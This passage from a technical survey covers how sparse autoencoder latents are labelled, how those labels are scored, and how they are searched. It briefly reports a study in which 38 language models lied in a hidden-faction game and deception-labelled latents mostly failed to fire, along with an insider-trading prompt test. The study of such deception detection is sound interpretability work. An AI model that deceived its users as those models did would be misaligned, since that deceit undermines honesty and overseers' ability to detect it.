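The cheaper version of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models don't offer. Simulation with those models has to use the other version, which predicts one token at a time and would cost $219,000 per 100,000 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

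Even the cheaper scoring methods cost more than writing the labels. Scoring a label by fuzzing costs about 34 times as much as writing it. For a library of 50 million latents, fuzzing would cost about $340,000 and the embedding score about $25,000.

Paulo and colleagues got the human ratings by asking people how well 81 labels fitted 700 contexts in total, with at least five per label. The four answers ran from "not related to the text" to a correct description of what activates the tokens. Fuzzing correlated best with the human ratings, but its lead over simulation and detection could be chance, because a correlation of 0.60 from only 81 labels has a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.73. Its lead over the last two methods is too large to be chance.

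The ratings probably cover only contexts in which the latent was active, since the top answer makes little sense otherwise. If so, people could still give the top rating to a label that is much too broad. Agreement with the ratings would then be good evidence that a score penalizes labels that miss the pattern, but weak evidence that it penalizes labels that are too broad.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with one another on 800 labels. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.79 between embedding and surprisal, but only 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. Fuzzing and simulation mostly test whether the label names the right tokens, while embedding and surprisal mostly test whether it names the right kind of text. Detection correlated fairly well with both fuzzing (0.73) and embedding (0.71). Detection and fuzzing are a good choice for a library that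 can store only two scores per label, because a disagreement between them shows what is wrong with the label.

### How the choice of test texts changes a score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a version of detection. GPT-4o-mini writes labels for 1,000 latents and then judges 14 texts for each. Two are the latent's strongest contexts, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activation, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 texts judged correctly.

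On SAEBench's test, a judge that marks no text as active is right about the ten random texts and scores 71%. The same judge would score 50% on Delphi's test, which has equal numbers of activating and other texts. SAEBench and Delphi scores therefore should not be compared directly, although both are proportions of correct answers on what looks like the same task.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.839 on the SAEBench test for a standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B, or 11.7 of 14 texts judged correctly. Labels with opposite faults could produce that average. If the judge never marked a random text as active, it would need to find only 44% of the activating texts, which would suggest that the labels are too narrow and searches will miss latents. The judge could also get this score by finding all four activating texts but wrongly marking more than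 a fifth of the random ones. That would suggest that the labels are too broad, so searches will return latents that don't belong.

Chanin repeated the test five times with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs have to differ by at least 0.016 for a single run of each to show a difference. That precision comes from averaging over many latents. For an individual label, one changed answer moves the score by about 0.07, so scores of 0.79 and 0.93 differ by only two correct answers. A gap that size between two search results is weak evidence that one label is more accurate than the other.

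A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked three other SAEBench metrics on artificial data, where the true features are known, but couldn't check the label test this way because the artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe. The label test also failed to distinguish four similar SAEs. Its scores varied more between training runs of the same design, and between stages of the same run, than between designs.

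*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that baselines with random features scored 0.87 on interpretability, nearly as high as the 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found a larger gap when they labelled the latents of a randomly initialised SAE. The median fuzzing score was 0.55 for those labels, compared with 0.51 for random labels and 0.76 for a trained SAE. The two comparisons used different baselines and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other.

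### Why a good score can go with many false alarms

Activating contexts are far rarer in real text than in any of these tests. Suppose that a latent is active in one context in 1,000, and that a scorer with the label accepts 85% of the activating contexts (sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the others (specificity). This label scores 0.90 on a balanced test, well above the median of about 0.75 in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

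Now apply the label to 100,000 ordinary contexts. The latent is active in 100 of them, and the scorer flags 85 of those. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Of the 5,080 flagged contexts, only 85 really activate the latent, or about 1.7%. In general, if $p$ is the share of contexts that activate the latent, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$\text{share of flagged contexts that are true} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

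The assumed figures are, if anything, too favorable to the label. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), labels written from ordinary activating texts covered 71% of the latent's other activating texts, compared with 38% for labels written from artificially generated examples. With a sensitivity of 71%, the share of true contexts falls to 1.4%.

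Sensitivity matters much less here than specificity. For half of the flagged contexts to actually activate the latent, the scorer would have to reject about 99.9% of the contexts that don't. None of the usual tests can establish that for an individual label. If the scorer raises no false alarms on 100 random texts, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and then fewer than 3% of the flagged contexts would activate the latent. With SAEBench's ten random texts, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

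So a latent found by searching a library may be much narrower than its label. The label "open-source software" may correctly describe the texts on which a latent fires, even though the latent doesn't fire on most texts about open-source software. Some false alarms will also come from the scorer's mistakes rather than errors in the label, and a single number doesn't show how many come from each. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines the separate question of whether a latent fires reliably on new texts that resemble its known examples.

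### Harder texts to rule out

Random texts are easy to reject because they seldom have anything to do with the label. Few of them contain "stop", for example, so the label "the word 'stop'" will score almost perfectly even for the latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts can't show whether a latent fires on a token in any context or only in a particular one.

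Neuronpedia had a label of this kind for a Gemma latent. The label described third-person singular verbs, but the latent fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label would probably have passed a fuzzing test, since a marked "Hates" fits it and a random marked word usually doesn't. He and colleagues exposed the error by generating texts from the label and finding that the texts didn't activate the latent.

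A better test includes texts that look as if they should activate the latent but don't. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi select these "close negatives" by their similarity to the activating texts. They argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and not to account for polysemantic latents. Their tests exposed biases in earlier labelling methods that ordinary tests had missed. They also propose labels made of separate components, so that a latent that responds to two unrelated things can have a description for each. This format, combined with a tree-based explainer that revises labels step by step, produced better labels.

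Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used AUROC to score labels for 100 random latents in each of eight models, once against random inactive texts and once against harder texts, on which a latent with a similar direction fires. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels, and Mistral Small judged them.

| Model | Random texts | Harder texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
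| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Across all eight models, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.68. The differences between models also shrank. Labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.08 higher than labels for GPT-2 on random texts, but no higher on the harder ones. The labels for the newer models seem to get the general subject right more often but to be no better at separating a latent from its neighbours. The harder test is closer to what a searcher needs, because it measures whether labels tell similar latents apart.

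Researchers can also create hard examples for a particular latent. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write counterexamples for latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Some of the texts should activate the latent if the claim is true, and others should not. This takes more work per latent than picking existing texts, so it makes most sense for the few candidates that a search has already found.

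Delisle and Tan's results also show how much a label's score depends on which models write and judge it. They looked separately at the 100 latents in each SAE whose removal most damages the model's predictions. For GPT-2, the labels for these latents scored 0.47 on random texts when Qwen wrote them and Mistral judged, which is no better than guessing. When the two models swapped roles, the labels for the same latents scored 0.67.

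### When human experts score worse than the automatic labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne set out to improve on Delphi's labels but came to question the scores. They did the study in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. They first checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A label had to account for most of the latent's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

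By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven didn't match the range of texts on which the latent fires, and seven described input text when the latent was about what the model would write next. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words when 14 would have been enough. Only two were factually wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the latent fires on tokens that end in "u".

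The 38% includes long-winded labels, which can still bring up the right latent in a search, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. Counting only the labels that are wrong or have the wrong range gives 9 in 50, or 18%. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval around 38% runs from about 26% to 52%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could examine weak activations, test its guesses on new sentences, and steer the model. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels by human interpretability experts, who could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic labels and did all the scoring. The table gives average scores in percent for the 27 latents that had all three labels.

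| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 latents |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 latents |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 latent |

The human experts' labels scored only slightly above guessing on detection and fuzzing, but almost as high as the other labels on the embedding score. They matched the activating texts in subject nearly as well as the others did, but the scorer did much worse when it had to use them as rules. Since a search by description also compares embeddings, the human labels might serve a searcher about as well as Delphi's, despite averaging 16 points lower.

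Parkhamchuk and Payne also sorted the latents by the share of each latent's activations that fall on its most common token, and found that the scores fell as the latents became more diffuse. In the next table, "best" is the average score when each latent keeps its highest-scoring label.

| Share on the most common token | Latents | Best | Delphi | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 70.0 |
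| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 67.0 |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 59.5 |

These results may arise because many latents have no simple description. The contexts that activate them most strongly seem to follow a clear pattern, but more than 98% of their activations are weaker and much noisier, so an accurate label needs qualifications. Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards this explanation and attribute the problem to feature splitting, absorption and polysemantic latents, though they call their evidence weak. It would explain why the agent did no better than Delphi despite its extra tools, and why even the best label scored only 77% on the most diffuse latents.

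The other explanation is that the scorer can't use a careful label properly. The first latent in the set is good evidence for this. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label scored 59%. It described the latent as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, and the two extra phrases are too rare to cause many false alarms among random texts, so a competent judge should have given the two labels almost the same score.

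The human labels also did badly on the latents with one dominant token, which are the easiest to describe, scoring 70%. Delphi's labels averaged 89.5% on these latents, so a lack of clean descriptions can't explain the gap. The "so far" example suggests that poor labeling by the experts doesn't explain it either, as does a label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, which held up in manual tests but scored about 30%.

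The fall in scores for diffuse latents fits both explanations. A scorer can handle a narrow latent by looking for one word, but a diffuse latent requires judgement, so a weak scorer would struggle even with a perfect label. On balance, the study is better evidence against the scorer than against the latents, although both may contribute to the fall. It can't show how much each contributes, because it used a single scorer and only 27 latents from one layer of one small model, with five in each of three groups. Intruder detection, in which a judge looks for the odd text out without seeing any label, would help to separate the two explanations.

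The agent had a steering tool for finding latents that are about the model's output, but hardly used it, because correctly describing an effect on output didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. In one case it tried 45 rewordings of a label for a gain of 2%, without investigating the latent any further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. If a library's labels were chosen by score in this way, "The phrase 'so far'" would be used instead of the human label, and a search for "to date" could then miss the latent.

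## Searching the labels by meaning

Neuronpedia's "Search Explanations" tool compares embeddings instead of spellings. Phrases with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so a search for "cat" also finds latents with labels such as "feline", "tabby" and "animal".

The operator of a library runs every label through an embedding model once and stores the vectors. When someone types a query, the same model turns it into a vector $q$. The search program compares $q$ with the vector $\ell$ of each label, usually by cosine similarity,

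$$\cos(q,\ell) = \frac{q \cdot \ell}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert \ell \rVert},$$

and returns the latents whose labels have the highest values. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In this invented example, a library has three labels and each vector has three numbers instead of hundreds. The query is "flattery", and its vector is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3.

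| Label | Vector | Length | Product with the query | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments and expressions of praise | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | 20 | 0.95 |
| A speaker agreeing with whatever the listener says | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Instructions for baking bread | (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |

The label about compliments comes first, although someone who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users would probably care more about the second result. Ranking by the product alone, without dividing by the lengths, would put the label about baking bread second. That label still appears at the bottom of the list because a ranking has no natural cut-off. If the library had no label about flattery or anything close to it, some other label would come first and the results page would look much the same.

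### The vectors behind Neuronpedia's search

Neuronpedia uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The model's full vectors have 3,072 numbers, but the site requests a shortened version with 256. At four bytes a number, vectors for 50 million labels take up about 51 GB at the shorter length and 614 GB at the full length. Comparing a query with every label takes 12.8 billion multiplications with the shorter vectors and 154 billion with the full ones.

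Nobody seems to have published a test of how much accuracy the shorter vectors lose on feature labels. A smaller library can store full-length vectors instead. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a search tool for Gemma 2 2B, uses the same embedding model and keeps all 3,072 numbers. Its 26 SAEs have 16,384 latents each, so the vectors for the whole model need only about 5 GB.

A query has to go through the same embedding model as the labels, because vectors from two different models can't be compared. This is why a private copy of Neuronpedia returns no results for a label search until its owner supplies an OpenAI key.

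Users can search everything at once or limit the search to one release, one model or particular SAEs, as the search box on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page shows. Limiting the search is usually sensible for a question about one model, since the first page of results can otherwise include labels from any of forty models.

### What a high rank leaves open

The ranking compares the query with each label and doesn't use the latent's activations. A wrong label therefore ranks as high as a correct one with the same wording. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's small sample, 18% of labels were wrong or had the wrong range. At that rate, three or four of the first 20 results would have a bad label.

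A correct label can also leave out a latent's limits. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user searched for "plant" and chose a latent at layer 4 labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One of the texts that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. The latent seems to respond mainly to the word, so it would be poor at detecting botany in a text about oaks and ferns.

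In another example, a search for "superhero" led to latent 6610, labeled "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The user then tested superhero names and found that a second latent, 9638, also responded to them. Latent 9638 was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded from these tests that 6610 was about heroes in general and 9638 about entertainment franchises. Comparing the labels would not have supported this conclusion.

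Large SAEs often have several latents for closely related ideas. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) lists the five latents in Claude 3 Sonnet most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". They respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A label search for the Golden Gate Bridge should return most of these, but small differences in wording would decide their order.

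All five come from one SAE at one layer. Neighbouring layers tend to have latents for the same things because all layers share the residual stream, so a search across a whole model can return many near-duplicates. Which of them matters depends on how the model uses each one, which the labels don't describe.

Li and colleagues' tool tries to help by recommending a layer. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels nearest to the query and counts how many belong to each layer. It then ranks the layers by each count and averages the three ranks:

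$$\text{AvgRank}(\text{layer}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{Rank}_{10} + \text{Rank}_{100} + \text{Rank}_{1000}\big).$$

This ranks layers with many matching labels higher, so a layer that splits a concept among thirty narrow latents will rank above a layer with a single good one. The count for the nearest ten is also coarse, because at least 16 of the 26 layers have none of those ten labels and tie for last place. For "plant", the tool recommended the early layers, where the user found the latent that also fired on a factory. The recommendation is a reasonable place to start reading, but weak evidence about where the model represents plants.

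### How the wording of a query changes the results

An ambiguous query gets a single vector that blends its meanings. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which can refer to a financial rate, a hobby or attention. Adding a few words, as in "interest rates on loans", usually fixes this.

Their tool also has GPT-4o suggest rewordings. For "plant" it proposed "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", and the user adopted this because more labels were then highly similar to the query. The extra words help rule out "plant" in the sense of a factory. But the higher similarity is weak evidence of better results, since many Neuronpedia labels begin with phrases like "references to" or "terms and phrases related to". A query in the same style will be closer to all of those labels, including those unrelated to plants.

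For broad subjects, several narrow queries work better than one general query. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes using latents to sort and search collections of documents. If a user wants to group news articles by topic, a language model first suggests phrases such as "sports" and "politics". The program then finds the latents nearest to each phrase, for example the top 100, and merges the lists. The language model is instructed to suggest up to ten phrases for a broad subject and two to four for something like positive versus negative sentiment, and to avoid catch-all words such as "style" and "content".

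Embedding models tend to place a phrase close to its negation, because the two share a subject and the word "not" changes the vector only a little. A search for "text that is not sarcastic" will probably return latents for sarcasm, so it is better to search for what the text does contain, such as "sincere" or "earnest". Negation in labels causes the same problem, as with the SAGE label that mentions hamsters only to exclude them.

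Specific queries can miss a latent if its label is vague. Someone searching for tax law won't find a tax-law latent labeled "important words in formal documents", except perhaps far down the results. When Meng and colleagues filtered labels for training data, they told the judging model to be wary of "things", "terms", "important words" and broad comma-separated lists.

Labels that list several meanings are a problem for a different reason. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector of a list is the average of the vectors of its $k$ items, and that those vectors are orthogonal and equally long. A query that matches one item exactly then has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the whole label, which is 0.71 for two items, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. A latent whose label correctly lists five unrelated meanings could therefore rank below one whose label is only loosely related to the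 query.

### Abstract concepts and behaviours

Searches work best for concepts that people name when they write about them, such as cats or bridges. A tone or a style of argument is harder to find, because the explainer is given the words a latent fires on and tends to describe those. Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary answers with answers in an "organized" tone and looked for the latents that differed most. One of these was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". It was useful for detecting the tone, but a search for "organized" would probably miss it.

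Searching for behaviours raises a further difficulty, because a label that names a behaviour may describe texts that discuss it rather than texts that show it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which each model secretly belonged to one faction and could win by claiming to belong to the other. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then checked Gemma latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Most of these latents were inactive on most of the lies. Only one, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

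The labels may still be correct. There is no reason to expect a latent for texts about misinformation to fire on a short statement such as "I am a Liberal", which is a lie only because of the role the model was given earlier. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give no activation rates, so the study can't show how often latents with deception-related labels fail to fire when the model lies. It does show that a search for "deception" may return a page of plausible labels but no latent that fires when the model deceives.

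A second test used 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. The latents that best separated prompts that led to a trade from those that led to a refusal had labels like "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which someone looking for dishonesty is unlikely to type. But these latents may only reflect differences in how the prompts were written, so they aren't necessarily the ones a searcher should have found.

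Behaviours that are visible in the text are easier to search for. Jiang and colleagues searched for documents with the query "model stuck in repetitive loop". An ordinary embedding search returned a document about such loops, while the search through latents returned one that repeated itself, "de la peur et de la peur et", because the library had a latent labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop". An explainer can recognise repetition from a few examples, but recognising a lie requires knowing the truth. Searchers should therefore also try describing how a behaviour looks on the page, such as "excessive praise for the user's question" for flattery.

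### Keywords, maps and language models

The simplest alternative is to look for exact words in the labels. A keyword search for "Dart" finds every label that names the programming language, even if an embedding model would place other programming languages just as close to the query. If the search returns nothing, the searcher knows that no label uses the word. But a keyword search for "cat" misses "feline", and if it matches parts of words, it also returns "education" and "category". Jiang and colleagues handled the first problem with lists of words. To check whether latents were relevant to Croatian text, they accepted labels that contained "croatian", "russian" or "slavic". Running both a keyword search and an embedding search takes almost no extra work and catches some of the mistakes of each.

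Label maps suit people who don't yet know what to search for. OpenAI made an early one in 2023 from its labels for GPT-2 neurons. According to a passage Willison quotes, it embedded each label, clustered the vectors and had GPT-4 name the clusters. Later maps also use UMAP, a method that flattens long vectors into two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents a searchable UMAP map of 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, a large share of which concern programming and code.

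Li and colleagues' map has 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user zooms in, and a red pin marks the query. The results for "superhero" fell in clusters named "power", "spiritual" and "individuals", so someone who browsed only one of these areas would have missed the rest. One participant in their user study complained that the map didn't separate relevant latents from irrelevant ones clearly enough. Some of that is unavoidable when 3,072 dimensions are reduced to two. The points on the map are also embedded labels, so two latents sit side by side because their descriptions are similar, even if their directions in the model have little in common.

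A language model can also read the labels and pick out the ones that fit. It can handle negation and several conditions at once, which a single cosine similarity can't. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tried this on CT and MRI scans in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. MedGemma 27B wrote each latent's label from the images that activated it most strongly and their metadata, such as scan type.

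To find images, a language model reads a clinical request and selects the latents with matching labels. The program sets each selected latent to its average activation, which produces an artificial "fingerprint" of the image the user wants. It then returns the real images with the most similar fingerprints.

The researchers tested this with a single request, "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient". The DINOv3 library had three latents specific to abdominal CT, and the search returned correct images. The BiomedParse library had no abdominal latent that distinguished CT from MRI. The language model picked a mixture of latents, and the search returned images of the chest. Neither search captured the patient's age.

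Bad labels probably explain only part of the difference. In a separate check on the 100 clearest latents of each library, a judge picked the true label out of five for 83 DINOv3 latents and 70 BiomedParse latents, where guessing would get about 20 right. BiomedParse's main problem was that the right latent didn't exist, which a better reader of labels can't fix. Because the study tested only one request, it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence of how often it works.

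The main obstacle to searching with a language model alone is that it must read every label for each query. At about 30 tokens per label, that is roughly 490,000 tokens for one Gemma SAE with 16,384 latents, and 1.5 billion for a library of 50 million labels. The practical solution is to use an embedding search to make a shortlist and a language model to reorder it, as Jiang and colleagues do.

For image models, a search can skip the labels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same vector space. The method gives each neuron a vector in that space and compares it with a typed query such as "dog snout" or "watermarks". This avoids labeling errors, but CLIP's own errors still affect the results. A text version could embed each latent's activating contexts, but it would probably have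 trouble finding latents for repetitive loops, since ordinary embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic.

### How well label search works

Precision and recall would measure how well a query retrieves latents. Precision is the share of returned latents that track the concept, and recall is the share of all latents tracking the concept that the search returns. There seems to be no published measurement of either for a search of SAE labels. The embedding scores in the previous section are similar, but they measure how well a label retrieves texts.

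The nearest thing to a measurement is Jiang and colleagues' test of document retrieval. They used six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each about properties such as tone or reasoning style. The program found latents by the similarity of their labels to the query, had a language model rerank them, and scored each document by a weighted sum of the latents' activations. Another language model decided which documents were relevant. The measure was mean average precision. For one query with $R$ relevant documents, the average precision is

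$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{relevant ranks}} P(k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ documents that are relevant. If there are two relevant documents and they come first and fourth, the result is (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Averaging this over all queries gives the final score.

The latents generally matched or beat ordinary embedding searches of the documents. Results were slightly worse when the program skipped reranking and relied on label similarity alone. Writing new labels from chat and web texts improved retrieval on similar collections, which suggests that the original labels were limiting the search.

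This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the search has high precision or recall for latents. A weighted sum of many latents can rank documents well even if several of them are irrelevant and the search missed most of the relevant ones, as long as it found a few good ones. Both faults are acceptable for sorting documents but not for finding where a model represents a concept, because an irrelevant latent would be a wrong answer and a missed one might be the latent that the model uses.

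In Li and colleagues' user study, twelve students used the tool, and one task was to find the single latent most relevant to "negative emotions". The students rated the query page 4.5 out of 5, but the study doesn't report whether they found a good latent, and it had no answer key to check their choices against. Baker compares methods of finding latents for a given concept in image models and lists four earlier approaches, none of which searches written labels.

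Users can estimate precision for a query by opening the first 20 results and testing each one. If 14 pass, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. Recall is much harder to estimate because it requires knowing which relevant latents the search missed, and finding those takes a method that doesn't depend on labels. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes such a method as its main strategy for searching Claude 3 Sonnet's millions of latents. The team ran a well-chosen prompt through the model and looked at which latents were most active, using the labels as a kind of "variable name" to make the results quicker to read.

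## Searching with example texts and labelled data

Searching by description finds a latent only if the explainer described it in similar words. Anyone who can run the model can instead give it a text that contains the concept and see which latents fire. With a larger collection of texts, some with the concept and some without, they can score every latent in an SAE on how well it separates the two groups.

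### Running a text through the model

Neuronpedia calls the first method "search via inference". The user types a text and picks a set of SAEs, and the site runs the model and lists the latents with the highest activations. An example in Neuronpedia's documentation uses a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. A user who cares only about the title can select those words, and the site ranks latents by total activation on them. The first result is a latent that fires on "Great", which is correct but little help to someone looking for a latent about Victorian novels.

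In April 2025 the site added a search that lists the top latents for each token separately. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes two filters for it. One hides latents above a chosen density, because latents that fire very often appear in the results for almost any text. The other hides the start-of-text token, a marker before the first word, where activations can be high enough to obscure all the others. Unlike the older search, which can cover all the layers in a set, the per-token search covers only one SAE at a time, so a user who doesn't know which layer to look at has to repeat it.

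Lin used the per-token search to look for a latent that fires on words starting with "z". SAEs often lack a reliable latent of this kind because of feature absorption, in which a more specific latent, such as one for "zebra", fires instead of the general one. Lin therefore chose a Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to reduce this problem, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Lin also had to raise the density threshold, because a latent for all z-words is active in more texts than a latent for zebras, so the filter could have hidden it. The search found a promising latent, which fired on all 427 z-words that Lin then tested from a Scrabble list.

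The latent misses few z-words, if any, but the post describes no test on words that start with other letters. A latent that fired on every English word would also have scored 427 out of 427. Raising the density threshold makes this more of a worry, since it lets in latents that fire on many things. A few hundred words starting with "s" or "x" would have been a useful second test.

A text that contains the concept also activates latents for its other properties, such as its language, subject and punctuation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* often used several prompts, kept the latents that were active on all of them, and dropped any that were also active on "negative" prompts without the concept. In some cases Claude wrote the prompts, such as stories about AIs pretending to be good. Images needed the most filtering, because some latents fired strongly on many unrelated pictures. After the latents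 active on a picture of Taylor Swift were removed, the top four for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge were the bridge latent, two latents for San Francisco and its phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

An all-or-nothing filter works for a handful of texts but becomes too strict as the number grows. If a latent fires on 90% of the texts that contain a concept, and its misses are independent, it has only a 35% chance of firing on all ten of ten such texts. Scoring each latent works better for larger sets.

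### Scoring latents on two sets of texts

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, divides the existing ways of finding latents into automatic interpretation, which means writing labels, and contrastive methods. A contrastive method starts with a set $P$ of texts that show the concept and a set $N$ of texts that don't. It runs both through the model and ranks each latent $i$ by the difference in its average activation,

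$$s_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_i(x),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is, for example, the latent's highest activation on any token of text $x$.

This score favours latents with large activations. A latent that averages 50 on the first set and 40 on the second scores 10, while one that averages 4 and 0 scores only 4, although it probably separates the sets far better. Dividing the score by the typical spread of the latent's activations largely corrects this, and the result is called Cohen's d. Another solution is to count the texts on which the latent fires, ignoring how strongly it does so.

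Counting also gives precision and recall, this time for how well one latent picks out texts. Let TP be the number of positive texts on which the latent fires, FP the number of negative texts on which it fires, and FN the number of positive texts that it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. In this invented example, a searcher looking for latents about birds has 50 texts about birds and 950 about other things.

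| Latent | Fires on bird texts | Fires on other texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 10 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Latent B never fires on a negative text, but it misses four fifths of the positive ones. Perfect precision with low recall usually means that a latent represents a narrower concept, and a searcher who reads the ten texts B fires on might find that they are all about owls. Accuracy would barely distinguish the latents, since it is 98% for A, 96% for B and 95% for a latent that never fires.

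When there are few texts, some latents score well by luck. If 16,384 latents each fired on a random half of all texts, about 16 would perfectly separate five positive texts from five negative ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, saw this effect in SAEs for image models. Larger untrained SAEs matched human annotations better because they offered more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract an untrained SAE's score from a trained one's. A searcher can get most of the same protection by choosing latents on one half of the texts and measuring F1 on the other half. Even then, a recall of 40 out of 50 positive texts has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89.

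The Qwen team tested contrastive selection on toxic language in 13 languages. For each language it had 4,000 texts for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic. At each layer the team chose up to ten latents whose firing rates differed most between toxic and clean texts, and counted a new text as toxic if any of them fired. In English, F1 at the best layer was above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and a few latents did nearly as well as ten. The method did not use descriptions of the latents, and a tenth of the texts gave about 99% of the performance.

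A searcher also has to choose a layer. The layer whose best latent had the largest gap in firing rates usually performed best, or close to best, on the test texts. This gap is probably a better guide than the number of labels at each layer that resemble the query, because it reflects how the latents behave.

As with label scores, F1 is higher on a balanced test than on one where positive texts are rare. Latents with a precision and recall of 0.90 on a balanced test would have an F1 of only 0.47 on the bird example's 50 positive and 950 negative texts. F1 scores are comparable only when the share of positive texts is about the same.

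### Choosing a set of latents

In the bird example, adding latent B to A helps only if B fires on bird texts that A missed. If B's ten texts are the ten that A missed, the pair covers all 50 bird texts with ten false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.91. Picking the latents with the best individual scores tends to produce redundant sets, since good latents often fire on the same texts.

Klotz and colleagues' method avoids this by choosing latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best matches the concept, sets aside the examples that latent covers, and then picks the one that best matches the rest. It stops when adding another latent would not raise F1. On photographs of birds and everyday scenes, sets of up to three latents consistently matched the annotations more closely than single latents did, but much less closely than a probe trained directly on the model's activations.

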